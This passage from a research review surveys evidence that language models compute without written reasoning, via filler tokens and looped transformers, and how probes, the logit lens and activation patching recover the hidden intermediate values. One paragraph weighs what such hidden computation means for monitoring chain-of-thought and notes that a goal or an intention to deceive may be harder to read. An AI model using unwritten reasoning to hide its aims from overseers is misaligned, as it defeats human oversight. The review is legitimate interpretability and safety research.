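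The equations also included irrelevant variables, and Kimi K2 received a slightly easier version. On the two-fact task, filler corrected about 9 per cent of DeepSeek's answers, but the net gain was small, so it must also have made many correct answers wrong.

On the one-fact task, dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but numbers or letters in scrambled order did about 10 points worse. More filler helped up to a point, then the gains levelled off and shrank. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, as expected if the model uses the filler to work on the question, since computation at those earlier positions has no access to it.

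Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason in writing, also benefited from filler when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39 to 48 per cent on the two-fact task and from 31 to 46 per cent on the equations. Filler also helped when the model wrote it itself. When it followed the instructions, which it did in 71 per cent of attempts, it solved 29 per cent of the equations without filler and 46 per cent after writing out 25 numbers.

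### From question to filler to answer

Brauer and colleagues found that filler changes which parts of the prompt DeepSeek V3 attends to when it answers. With or without filler, the answer position gives most of its attention to the instructions and worked examples at the start of the prompt. Without filler, the question's share of attention peaks at 16 per cent, at layer 40. With filler, its share at that layer drops to 3 or 4 per cent, and the filler receives 13 per cent when there are 10 dots and 18 per cent when there are 100. The dots attend to the question and to earlier dots, so much of the information reaches the answer through them.

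The researchers used the logit lens to see what the dots contain. In the two-fact task, the first atomic number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. Only the addition needs both numbers. The second lookup does not depend on the first, although the left-to-right order may make it look that way.

When the model gave a wrong answer, both atomic numbers were usually still readable but the sum was almost absent. In DeepSeek, the sum was among the two strongest number tokens for 22 per cent of correct answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones. The model had apparently retrieved both facts but failed to add them. Some wrong answers about capital cities had a different cause, because the capital's name was harder to find.

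The equations seem less suited to dots, because each value depends on the one before. In the example above, the model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Without filler, these values appear in successively later layers at the answer position. With filler, they appear in the same layer order but are spread over many dots. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the position where it was written down. The dots thus seem to spread out the model's usual single-pass calculation rather than substitute for written steps.

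Four operations should fit within DeepSeek's 60 or so layers, so depth probably does not limit it on this task. Extra positions might help the model pick out the right variables or attempt the calculation more than once, but the study does not test these explanations.

The letter task is a kind of two-hop question, since the model has to find the capital before its last letter. If a model fails because it finishes the first hop after the layers that hold the second fact, adding dots should not help, because every dot passes through the layers in the same order. The gains from filler therefore suggest that some two-hop failures have another cause.

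### Swapping the contents of the dots

To test whether DeepSeek V3 uses the values at the dots, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that add the same number to two different facts, such as two people's ages at death. They copied only the dots' cached activations from the run on the first question into the run on the second. With 100 dots, this raised the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token. In 13 per cent of cases, that answer became the model's output.

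In a similar experiment with equations, the other question's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The model changed its answer in 35 per cent of cases but gave the other question's answer in only 6 per cent, so the swap more often disrupted the calculation than replaced it.

The exact position of a value also matters. In the two-fact task with 50 dots, the filler region had 53 token positions, and the first atomic number was readable at 12 of them. Copying those 12 had 93 per cent as much effect on the ranking as copying all 53, while copying the other 41 had little effect.

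These experiments show that the dots carry information about the particular question that influences the answer. The low rates of complete replacement suggest that the model does not rely on the dots alone. After the swap, it can still read the original question directly.

### Decoding the hidden values

The text shows only dots, so Brauer and colleagues tried to recover the hidden values from the activations without knowing the right answers. They applied the logit lens at every dot, in the second half of the network's layers, and subtracted whatever tended to appear for all questions. They then added up the scores and kept the 50 strongest tokens. The intermediate values were among the top two in 35 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task.

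The researchers also gave these lists to Claude, without the original question or answer, and asked it to guess what the model had been computing. Claude's first two guesses contained the right values in 82 to 94 per cent of cases. It was right only about 1 per cent of the time when given the list from a different question. Claude relied partly on words in the list, such as the names of chemical elements. When only the numbers were left, its success rate on DeepSeek's two-fact questions fell from 82 to 36 per cent.

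This makes filler less of an obstacle to oversight than it first appears, at least for a developer with access to the activations. But each of these tasks has intermediate values that can be expressed as a word or number, and nobody had trained the models to conceal them. The researchers expect that a goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to read. The method would also miss any computation in attention patterns or in directions that do not correspond to tokens.

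### Thirteen models on the same tasks

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 13 recent models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with filler.

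| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 → 91.7 | 65.7 → 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
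| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | 99.3 → 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 | 31.5 → 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Changes of two or three points in the middle of the range could be due to chance. The researchers could not fully prevent the models marked with asterisks from reasoning in writing. They discarded the responses that contained written reasoning, and the remaining responses were probably to easier problems.

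This casts doubt on the largest gain in the table. When asked to count before answering, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning in about 90 per cent of responses, so its 92 per cent accuracy on arithmetic comes from only the other 10 per cent or so. This selection can affect accuracy. Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning in 61 per cent of responses and scored 67 per cent on the rest, but it scored 57 to 58 per cent when the researchers stopped it from doing so by writing the start of its answers themselves.

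GPT-5.5 was nearly perfect without filler, so it had almost no room to improve. The same was true of Qwen3.5-397B on multiplication. GLM-5 had plenty of room to improve on both tasks, but filler did not clearly help it on either, although its predecessor GLM-4.7 gained about four points on multiplication.

No change in the table means only that counting did not help with that task. Counting did not help Qwen3-235B here, but all 17 kinds of filler that Baherwani and colleagues tried improved its accuracy on another task, counting the variables in a piece of code. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that harmed accuracy most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had five or ten.

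Filler can also change how a model responds, apart from any hidden calculation. With a list of animal names as filler, a local copy of Qwen3.5-397B fell from 91 per cent accuracy on multiplication to near zero and produced long outputs instead of short answers.

### A gain without reading the question

Some gains from filler persist even when the filler positions cannot attend to the question. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with no worked examples, and using counting as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent. Accuracy was still 60.7 per cent when they stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them, which left those positions unable to do any work on the problem. In separate runs, filler raised accuracy from 42.1 to 50.4 per cent, and accuracy remained at 49.5 per cent when they blocked attention from the filler to the question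 alone.

Filler tokens may help by redistributing attention or by changing the positions of later tokens. They are unlikely to work as a cue to try harder, since removing the sentence in the prompt that mentioned the filler made no difference to Opus 4.5's performance on multiplication and little difference on arithmetic.

This result is compatible with the experiments on DeepSeek V3, where swapping the contents of the dots moved the answer towards that of another specific question. The two groups studied different models and tasks, and filler may help in more than one way. Evidence also differed between tasks within Qwen3-235B. On the variable-counting task, a probe could predict the right answer from activations at the filler with up to 70 per cent accuracy when the filler was animal names, compared with about 57 per cent at best without filler. But a rise in accuracy alone cannot show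 that a model has used the dots for hidden reasoning.

### Is there a size threshold?

Results for open models do not support a clear size threshold for using filler without special training, although the early failures and recent successes could suggest one at several hundred billion parameters. Filler helped Qwen3-235B on the variable-counting task, but counting as filler did not help Qwen3.5-397B on arithmetic or multiplication. Brauer and colleagues found a small gain for a 480-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on the letter task, from 43 to 47 per cent, but none on addition. Kimi K2.5, with 1 trillion parameters, gained on the two-fact task and the equations but not on nested arithmetic.

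Total size may also be the wrong measure, because the largest of these models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion per token and Kimi K2 about 32 billion, which is close to the size of a conventional mid-sized model.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may instead need some minimum ability at the task itself. In their comparison, no model clearly gained from filler if it solved fewer than a quarter of the arithmetic problems without it. But ability at the task can explain only part of the pattern. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both solved about a third of the problems without filler, and only Sonnet improved with it. GLM-4.7 also solved about a third on multiplication without filler, and it gained slightly.

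Any claim about a threshold also needs tests on smaller models. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested six kinds of filler, such as spaces, dots and dashes, on models including Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and ARC, a set of science questions. Accuracy rose by up to 12.4 percentage points. Smaller models tended to benefit from almost any filler, while the 32-billion-parameter model made smaller but steady gains.

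Taken at face value, these results rule out a threshold near 100 billion parameters. They also seem to conflict with those of Lanham and colleagues, who found no gain from dots on MMLU and ARC in a much larger model. The smaller models are newer, so the difference could come from training. Or the filler may have changed how the models responded to the prompt without enabling hidden computation. Using more than 64 padding tokens as filler severely reduced accuracy in every model except Llama. Swapping the contents of the filler between questions, as Brauer and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

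None of these studies tests models of increasing size from one family on a task that filler is known to help with and that every model can partly solve. The 2023 and 2026 studies used different tasks as well as different models, so nobody yet knows whether their results differ because of model size, training or the choice of questions.

With the right training, even a small model can learn to use filler tokens. A network with 34 million parameters learned to solve 3SUM with dots. Training a large model to use filler has proved harder. Baherwani and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B, but neither produced a benefit from filler that lasted at test time. During reinforcement learning on multiplication, the model soon began to use certain kinds of filler more often, including colours and fruits. But the reward depended only on the answer, so the model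 had no example of how to divide a problem among the extra positions.

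## Looped transformers as small models of deep hidden reasoning

A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it answers, so a network with few parameters can have the serial depth of a much larger one. Filler tokens, by contrast, give a model more positions to compute in but no more sequential steps. The added depth makes looped transformers attractive as small proxy models of deep hidden reasoning, although a deep model with separate weights in every layer may work differently.

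### Adding depth without adding parameters

An ordinary 32-layer transformer has a separate set of weights for each layer. A looped transformer of the same depth might have only four layers and apply them eight times. If f is this block of layers, h(k) is the residual stream after k loops and x is the input, each loop computes:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x)

After K loops, the output layer turns h(K) into a prediction. Some designs feed the input in again on every loop, while others use it only to set h(0). A block of L layers that runs K times has the depth of L × K layers but the parameters of only L. The Sokoban agent reuses its layers in a similar way.

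Looping saves parameters but not time, since each pass through the looped layers takes as long as running the same number of ordinary layers. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard software also caches attention data separately for each loop, so memory use grows with the number of loops.

### Why one copy of a fact can serve both hops

Small ordinary transformers often fail two-hop questions because they store the second fact only in their early layers and need it in the later ones. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, so a fact learned once is available on every loop.

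Suppose a model has learned that Dora's mentor is Emil and that Emil's home town is Faro, but only as separate facts. The prompt for the two-hop question consists of three tokens: "Dora", "mentor" and "home town". In a simplified model with two loops, the three positions would represent the following:

| | "Dora" | "mentor" | "home town" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Dora | mentor | home town |
| After loop 1 | Dora | Emil | home town |
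| After loop 2 | Dora | Emil | Faro |

On the first loop, attention copies "Dora" to the "mentor" position, where the MLPs look up Dora's mentor, Emil. On the second loop, attention copies Emil to the "home town" position, where the same MLPs look up his home town.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues tested this remedy in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), using an invented world the same size as Wang and colleagues'. Again, 5 per cent of the facts appeared in training only on their own. They trained a four-layer block with one, two, four or eight loops. With one loop, which makes the model an ordinary transformer, it never learned to combine these facts. With two loops it learned to after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four loops after about 2,000.

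An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which is as deep as the two-loop model, failed on these facts, as Wang and colleagues' model had. The two-loop model's success must therefore come from its shared weights.

Even the looped models learned to combine unfamiliar facts last. They first memorised their training examples, then learned to answer new questions about familiar facts. Their accuracy on unfamiliar facts started to rise only when they were almost perfect on these questions.

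### The remaining gap on unfamiliar facts

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *DiscoLoop*. They invented two groups of 500 entities each, A and B. The groups shared no entities but used the same 50 relations, and each entity had ten facts. The training data contained all 10,000 single facts and 10,000 two-hop questions about group A, but none about group B.

A model with two loops correctly answered 71.1 per cent of new questions about group A, but only 8.3 per cent of those about group B. An ordinary transformer with twice as many layers, each with its own weights, scored below 20 per cent on group A and about zero on group B. Looping helped, but it did not solve most of the problem with unfamiliar facts.

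The model got the first hop right in both groups. After one loop, its output layer gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1. This is not very surprising, because attention can't use later tokens. At "mentor", the model has received the same input as for the single fact "Dora's mentor is", and training has already taught it to answer "Emil" there.

The problem was the form in which the first loop left the bridge entity. On the first loop, the block receives clean token vectors, but on the second it receives its own output. Fu and colleagues compared the activation for each bridge entity with that entity's token vector. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was only 0.33 in group A and 0.27 in group B. Between the two loops, they then mixed in the token vector of the entity that the output layer ranked highest:

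h′ = (1 − α)h + α · norm(W[b])

Here h is the activation at the bridge position, W[b] is the token vector and α sets how much of it to add. Without retraining, α = 0.1 raised accuracy on group B from 8.3 to 25.9 per cent, and α of about 0.5 brought both groups close to 100 per cent. The model could therefore already retrieve the second fact when it received the bridge entity in a usable form. Balesni, Korbak and Evans had suspected a similar mismatch in Llama 3 8B.

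Fu and colleagues then built the correction into a new design, also called DiscoLoop. After each loop except the last, it adds an average of all token vectors, weighted by the probability p that the output layer gives each token v:

h′ = h + α · norm(Σ p_v W[v])

This model was nearly perfect on both groups. When the researchers wrote the facts and questions as English sentences, it scored about 95 per cent on unfamiliar facts, while the plain looped model still failed. It correctly answered many, but not all, three-hop questions about unfamiliar facts, while the plain looped model failed completely.

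Kohli and colleagues got better results from plain looping than Fu and colleagues did, probably because their test was easier. Only 5 per cent of their facts were unfamiliar, compared with half in Fu's two-group test, and the entities in those facts were not a separate population. Their training data also had 7.2 two-hop questions for each familiar fact, compared with two in Fu's. Both teams trained their models on two-hop questions to predict only the answer. Zhang and Chen's looped models were much less reliable when they had to predict every token, as a language model does. A looped model trained on text may therefore have a larger gap than Kohli's or Fu's results suggest.

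### Running more loops for longer chains

A looped transformer can run for more loops than it did in training. To test whether this lets it follow longer chains, Kohli and colleagues trained models on a smaller set of 2,000 facts, starting with two-hop questions and adding a hop whenever accuracy reached 95 per cent.

The number of training loops limited how many hops a model could handle. A model trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight learned chains of up to 16. With extra loops at test time, the six-loop model could answer questions of up to 17 hops, and the eight-loop model up to 24. Extra loops allowed a model to handle more hops only if it had trained with more than four loops.

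The model seems to learn a general rule for following a chain, and most of the difficulty lies in discovering that rule. In one run, where the number of loops varied between two and eight during training, the model needed over 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19 hops.

Too many loops make the answers worse, which researchers call overthinking. The model's preference for the right answer over its closest rival rises to a peak and then declines. The peak is lower for longer chains, which leaves less room for decline before the answer becomes wrong. Varying the number of loops in training slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The researchers also tried stopping the loop automatically once the output no longer changed much. This often ended the loop too early, so they also required high confidence in the answer.

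### Does looping offer more than depth?

If looping helped only by adding depth, an ordinary transformer of the same depth should do at least as well as a looped one, since it has more parameters. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a puzzle in which every intermediate step is known. The prompt lists the links of a cycle of 16 points in random order, then gives a starting point and a number of hops. If the links include 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, four hops from 3 lead to 9. The model does not have to store any facts, since all the links are in the prompt.

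The looped model ran a four-layer block eight times and had 3.2 million parameters. The ordinary model had 32 layers and 25.7 million parameters. For each of three learning rates, the table shows how many of five training runs solved the puzzle at every distance from 1 to 15 hops. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights.

| Peak learning rate | Looped model | Ordinary model |
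|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary model can represent a solution, but training finds one over a narrower range of learning rates. At the highest rate, the model also succeeded in two of five runs when the researchers scored predictions from three intermediate layers as well as the last.

Depth was still necessary, since at the highest learning rate no model with a total depth of eight layers or fewer solved the puzzle, looped or not. Looping also did not always work. On a cycle of 32 points, the looped model learned all distances up to six hops in one of three runs and at most one hop in the other two. The ordinary model never got beyond one hop.

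### Looped models trained on text

The closest comparison for language models is *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), in which Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues trained looped and ordinary models of equal depth on the Pile. According to Kohli and colleagues' summary, the looped models were relatively better at reasoning but worse at memorisation and at predicting text. Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped transformer can simulate a step of written reasoning with each loop, though the proof doesn't show that training will produce such a model.

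Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026) report figures for a similar comparison in *LoopFormer*. They trained models on 25 billion tokens from the Pile and tested them on ten language benchmarks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Distinct layers | Layers run per token | Perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 24 layers | 24 | 24 | 9.49 | 45.3 |
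| Ordinary, 12 layers | 12 | 12 | 9.98 | 44.9 |
| Plain looped | 3 | 24 | 10.91 | 42.9 |
| LoopFormer | 3 | 24 | 10.28 | 44.8 |

LoopFormer gives the block a signal for how far through the loops it is and trains it to work with fewer loops as well. It nearly matched the ordinary models' accuracy with far fewer parameters. But the 12-layer ordinary model predicted text better with half the computation, so for general text, separate layers work better than repeated ones. Much of this advantage probably comes from knowledge. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the plain looped model scored 34.7 per cent and the 24-layer ordinary model scored 42.0 per cent.

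Looping does not help a model store more facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a family of looped models called Ouro, found that looped and ordinary models with the same number of parameters can memorise about the same amount. Massoli and colleagues reproduced this with one, four and eight loops. So although a looped model can combine its facts more freely than an ordinary model of equal depth, it stores fewer of them because it has fewer parameters.

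The benefit of extra loops also levels off. *Parcae* (2026) reports that looped models can match ordinary ones up to twice their size, and that the best way to use more training compute is to increase the number of loops and the amount of text together. At test time, the gains from more loops follow a saturating exponential curve, in which each extra loop achieves a fixed fraction of the improvement still possible, so later loops add less.

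The best-studied looped language model is Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained it on 800 billion tokens and described it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has two ordinary layers, then four looped layers, then two more ordinary layers. With 32 loops, its depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues call it a proof of concept and report that extra loops dramatically improve its performance on reasoning tasks.

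Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, found much smaller gains from extra loops when Huginn could not write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, its accuracy rose from 3.1 per cent with four loops to 4.9 per cent with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. When it could write out its reasoning, it scored 25 or 38 per cent, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answer's format. The two findings are compatible if extra loops mainly make each written step more reliable. The GSM8K result also shows that great depth alone does not produce much hidden reasoning, since Huginn at 32 loops is deeper than Llama 3 70B but still cannot solve most word problems without written steps.

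### Searching for intermediate results in Huginn

Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether Huginn's loops contain a hidden chain of thought. They gave the model 2,000 arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately and ran 16 loops. It got 19 per cent right.

They read its activations with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes an activation through the model's two final layers. The readings varied sharply from layer to layer. At the first looped layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers, while the coda lens gave general words such as "answer". At the fourth, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens gave numbers.

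To look for separate steps, Lu and colleagues selected 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They used the layer best suited to each lens. For 2 × 3 + 1, a hidden chain of thought should make 6 prominent before 7. Instead, across the problems, the intermediate and final results both rose quickly in the early loops, and the final result usually ranked higher. The order reversed briefly around the sixth loop in most examples, and the researchers could not explain why.

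The result is weak evidence against hidden steps in looped models generally, because Huginn did poorly on the task and the researchers did not use probes or activation patching. They acknowledge that its reasoning may be too subtle or too widely distributed for their tools to detect.

### Steps that probes and patching reveal

Studies of smaller looped models have since found clear intermediate steps. Sesodia and colleagues trained probes to find each point along the route in their cycle puzzle. In the looped model, the probes found the points one after another as the loops progressed. In the ordinary model that had solved the puzzle at the lower learning rate, the probes were run on four-hop questions and found nothing beyond the starting point in the first 25 of 32 layers. All three intermediate points and the answer then appeared between layers 26 and 30.

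The number of hops a model completes in each loop can vary. On an eight-hop question, a model trained with 16 loops usually advanced about one hop per loop and finished by loop 12, while a model trained with only four loops completed several hops in each. The looped models seem to learn a step-by-step procedure and adjust the step size to the number of loops available.

To test whether the model uses these steps, Sesodia and colleagues replaced the activations at the answer position with those from a run with a different starting point. The model always completed the other route and gave that route's answer if the swap came late enough, which meant after the second loop in two training runs and after the sixth in another.

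They also copied activations from a prompt with a different cycle. If the copied state held only the current point, the model should have continued from there along the new cycle. It did so in just one of five runs, so the state usually depends on more than the current point.

In the cycle puzzle, the model finds its facts in the prompt. Massoli and colleagues looked for the same kind of progression in chains of remembered facts, using a model that Kohli and colleagues had trained with six loops. Probes could again find the intermediate entities in order. The researchers then changed only the part of the activation that identifies the entity, at one token position in a ten-hop question:

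h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

The donor activation comes from another question that ends with the same relations, and P keeps only the directions the probe uses to tell entities apart. After a change at any point from the second to the fifth loop, the model gave the answer implied by the new entity in 79 to 97 per cent of cases. Random changes of the same size were 68 to 82 percentage points less effective.

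One more loop usually changed the next two entities in the chain, and sometimes the third, but not the fourth. When the donor question had reached the same entity by another route, the model still gave its original answer in more than 99.5 per cent of cases. The model therefore represents an entity in much the same way whichever route led to it, which a general lookup procedure requires.

Intermediate steps can be present even when a vocabulary readout doesn't reveal them. In the single-author preprint *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a 30-million-parameter model with Kohli and colleagues' recipe. The right answer abruptly became the top-ranked token within a single loop, and this happened later for longer chains. The intermediate entities never became readable through the output layer.

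Lam-Muir suggests that the answer becomes a definite choice only where the output layer reads it. This describes the readout well but does not rule out ordered steps beneath it. Massoli and colleagues used probes to find such steps in a model of the same kind. They also found each entity at the position of the relation that leads to it, whereas Lam-Muir's analysis centres on the answer position.

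The choice of readout may therefore explain part of Lu and colleagues' negative result. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that training explains the rest. Huginn was trained with a different number of loops at each training step, and the training signal reached only the last eight loops. Ordinary text rarely has one correct intermediate result for each reasoning step. The small models were trained on far more regular tasks, so their orderly steps may not form in a model that learns from general text.

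### Finishing before the last loop

A looped model may need all its loops to recall even a single fact, although recall doesn't inherently require them. When Massoli and colleagues had an eight-loop model memorise facts about 20,000 people, nearly all the information was readable about halfway through the loops. With 100,000 people, reaching that point took 84 per cent of the loops. Four-loop models needed a similar share of their loops, so recall seems to use more loops when more are available.

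When the researchers scored the model's predictions after every loop, not just the last, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop. In the tests so far, late recall depends on both how a model was trained and how much it stores.

Activations can also keep changing after a model has found its answer. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied two small looped models for puzzles such as Sudoku. Close to a solution, the activations oscillated slowly, which made the rest of the network take longer to settle. Removing the oscillation once, near the solution, let the other activations settle sooner without changing the answer. But suppressing it before the answer had stabilised reduced accuracy in the model where they tested this.

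Lam-Muir found something similar in the recipe-trained model. After the right answer had appeared, most of the remaining change in the activations was in their overall scale, which hardly affected the output. Counting loops until the activations stop changing therefore overestimates how many the model needs.

### A search procedure that repeats

Another way to reuse weights is to feed a model's final activation back in as the next input vector instead of writing a token. Like block looping, this returns a late result to the early layers without writing it out, but it adds a new position each time. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, compared this method with others on a graph-search task, in which the model receives a list of links and has to identify which of two points can be reached from a given start.

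All the models had the same four-layer design and trained on questions of three to six hops. On questions of seven to twelve hops, the two that fed activations back did best. A model that wrote out its reasoning did worst, although it did well on shorter questions and saw the correct steps in training. It tended to choose its first step by how many links each point had, a shortcut that worked less well on longer questions.

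The most successful model produced six vectors in six feedback steps and had to answer from these alone. Cheng and Zhang changed a link at a chosen distance from the start and copied the resulting vectors into the original run. Changes near the start affected the answer from early vectors onward, while more distant changes affected it only through later vectors. A search that works outward from the start should produce this pattern. The model could cover more than one hop per step, and its accuracy hardly changed with five or seven steps instead of six.

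The researchers also removed as many attention heads and MLPs as they could from the repeated computation. With only eight of the 20 components left, the model gave the same answer as the full model on 90.9 per cent of longer questions, compared with 55.8 per cent when the eight were chosen at random. A small part of the network, reused in each repetition, therefore does most of the search.

### What should carry over to models without shared weights

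Looped transformers are useful proxies because researchers can change their depth without changing the number of parameters. In most families of ordinary models, the two grow together. The results confirm that depth limits how many dependent steps a model can take, and this limit should apply to any transformer.

The finding that intermediate entities appear in order and influence the answer should also carry over, since ordinary models already show this on two-hop questions such as the one about Dallas. The finding that storing more facts delays recall should carry over as well, since Massoli and colleagues also saw this delay in small ordinary transformers.

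The ability to combine unfamiliar facts depends on sharing weights across layers. A looped model's two-hop accuracy would therefore be a poor guide to that of an ordinary model with equal depth and training, and would probably be too high. But looping may also help large ordinary models. Back-patching in effect adds a loop by sending a late activation through earlier layers again, and it corrected the answers to over half of the questions that Llama 3 70B had failed.

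The mismatch that Fu and colleagues found could also affect ordinary models, but differently. A looped block has to accept both token vectors and its own output, whereas the upper layers of an ordinary model receive only activations and can specialise in them, though they still need examples to learn from. Mixing in the bridge entity's token vector, as Fu and colleagues did, would help show what goes wrong in a given model. Accuracy might rise if the upper layers store the second fact but cannot use the bridge entity in its current form, and should stay low if they don't store the fact.

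Overthinking and slow settling are unlikely to carry over to ordinary models, which don't apply the same layers repeatedly. It is also doubtful that the even spacing of the steps carries over. Small ordinary models trained on the cycle puzzle did nearly all the work in their last few layers, while Llama 3 70B typically completes both hops by layer 31 of 80, so neither kind of small network is a guide to where a large language model does its reasoning.

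Most of the mechanistic evidence comes from models with at most about 30 million parameters, trained on artificial tasks. Saunshi and colleagues proposed a training penalty that could help narrow the gap between looped and ordinary models by making the layers of an ordinary transformer more alike but not identical. Researchers could train models with progressively weaker penalties and see whether the ability to combine unfamiliar facts fades gradually or disappears as soon as the layers can differ.
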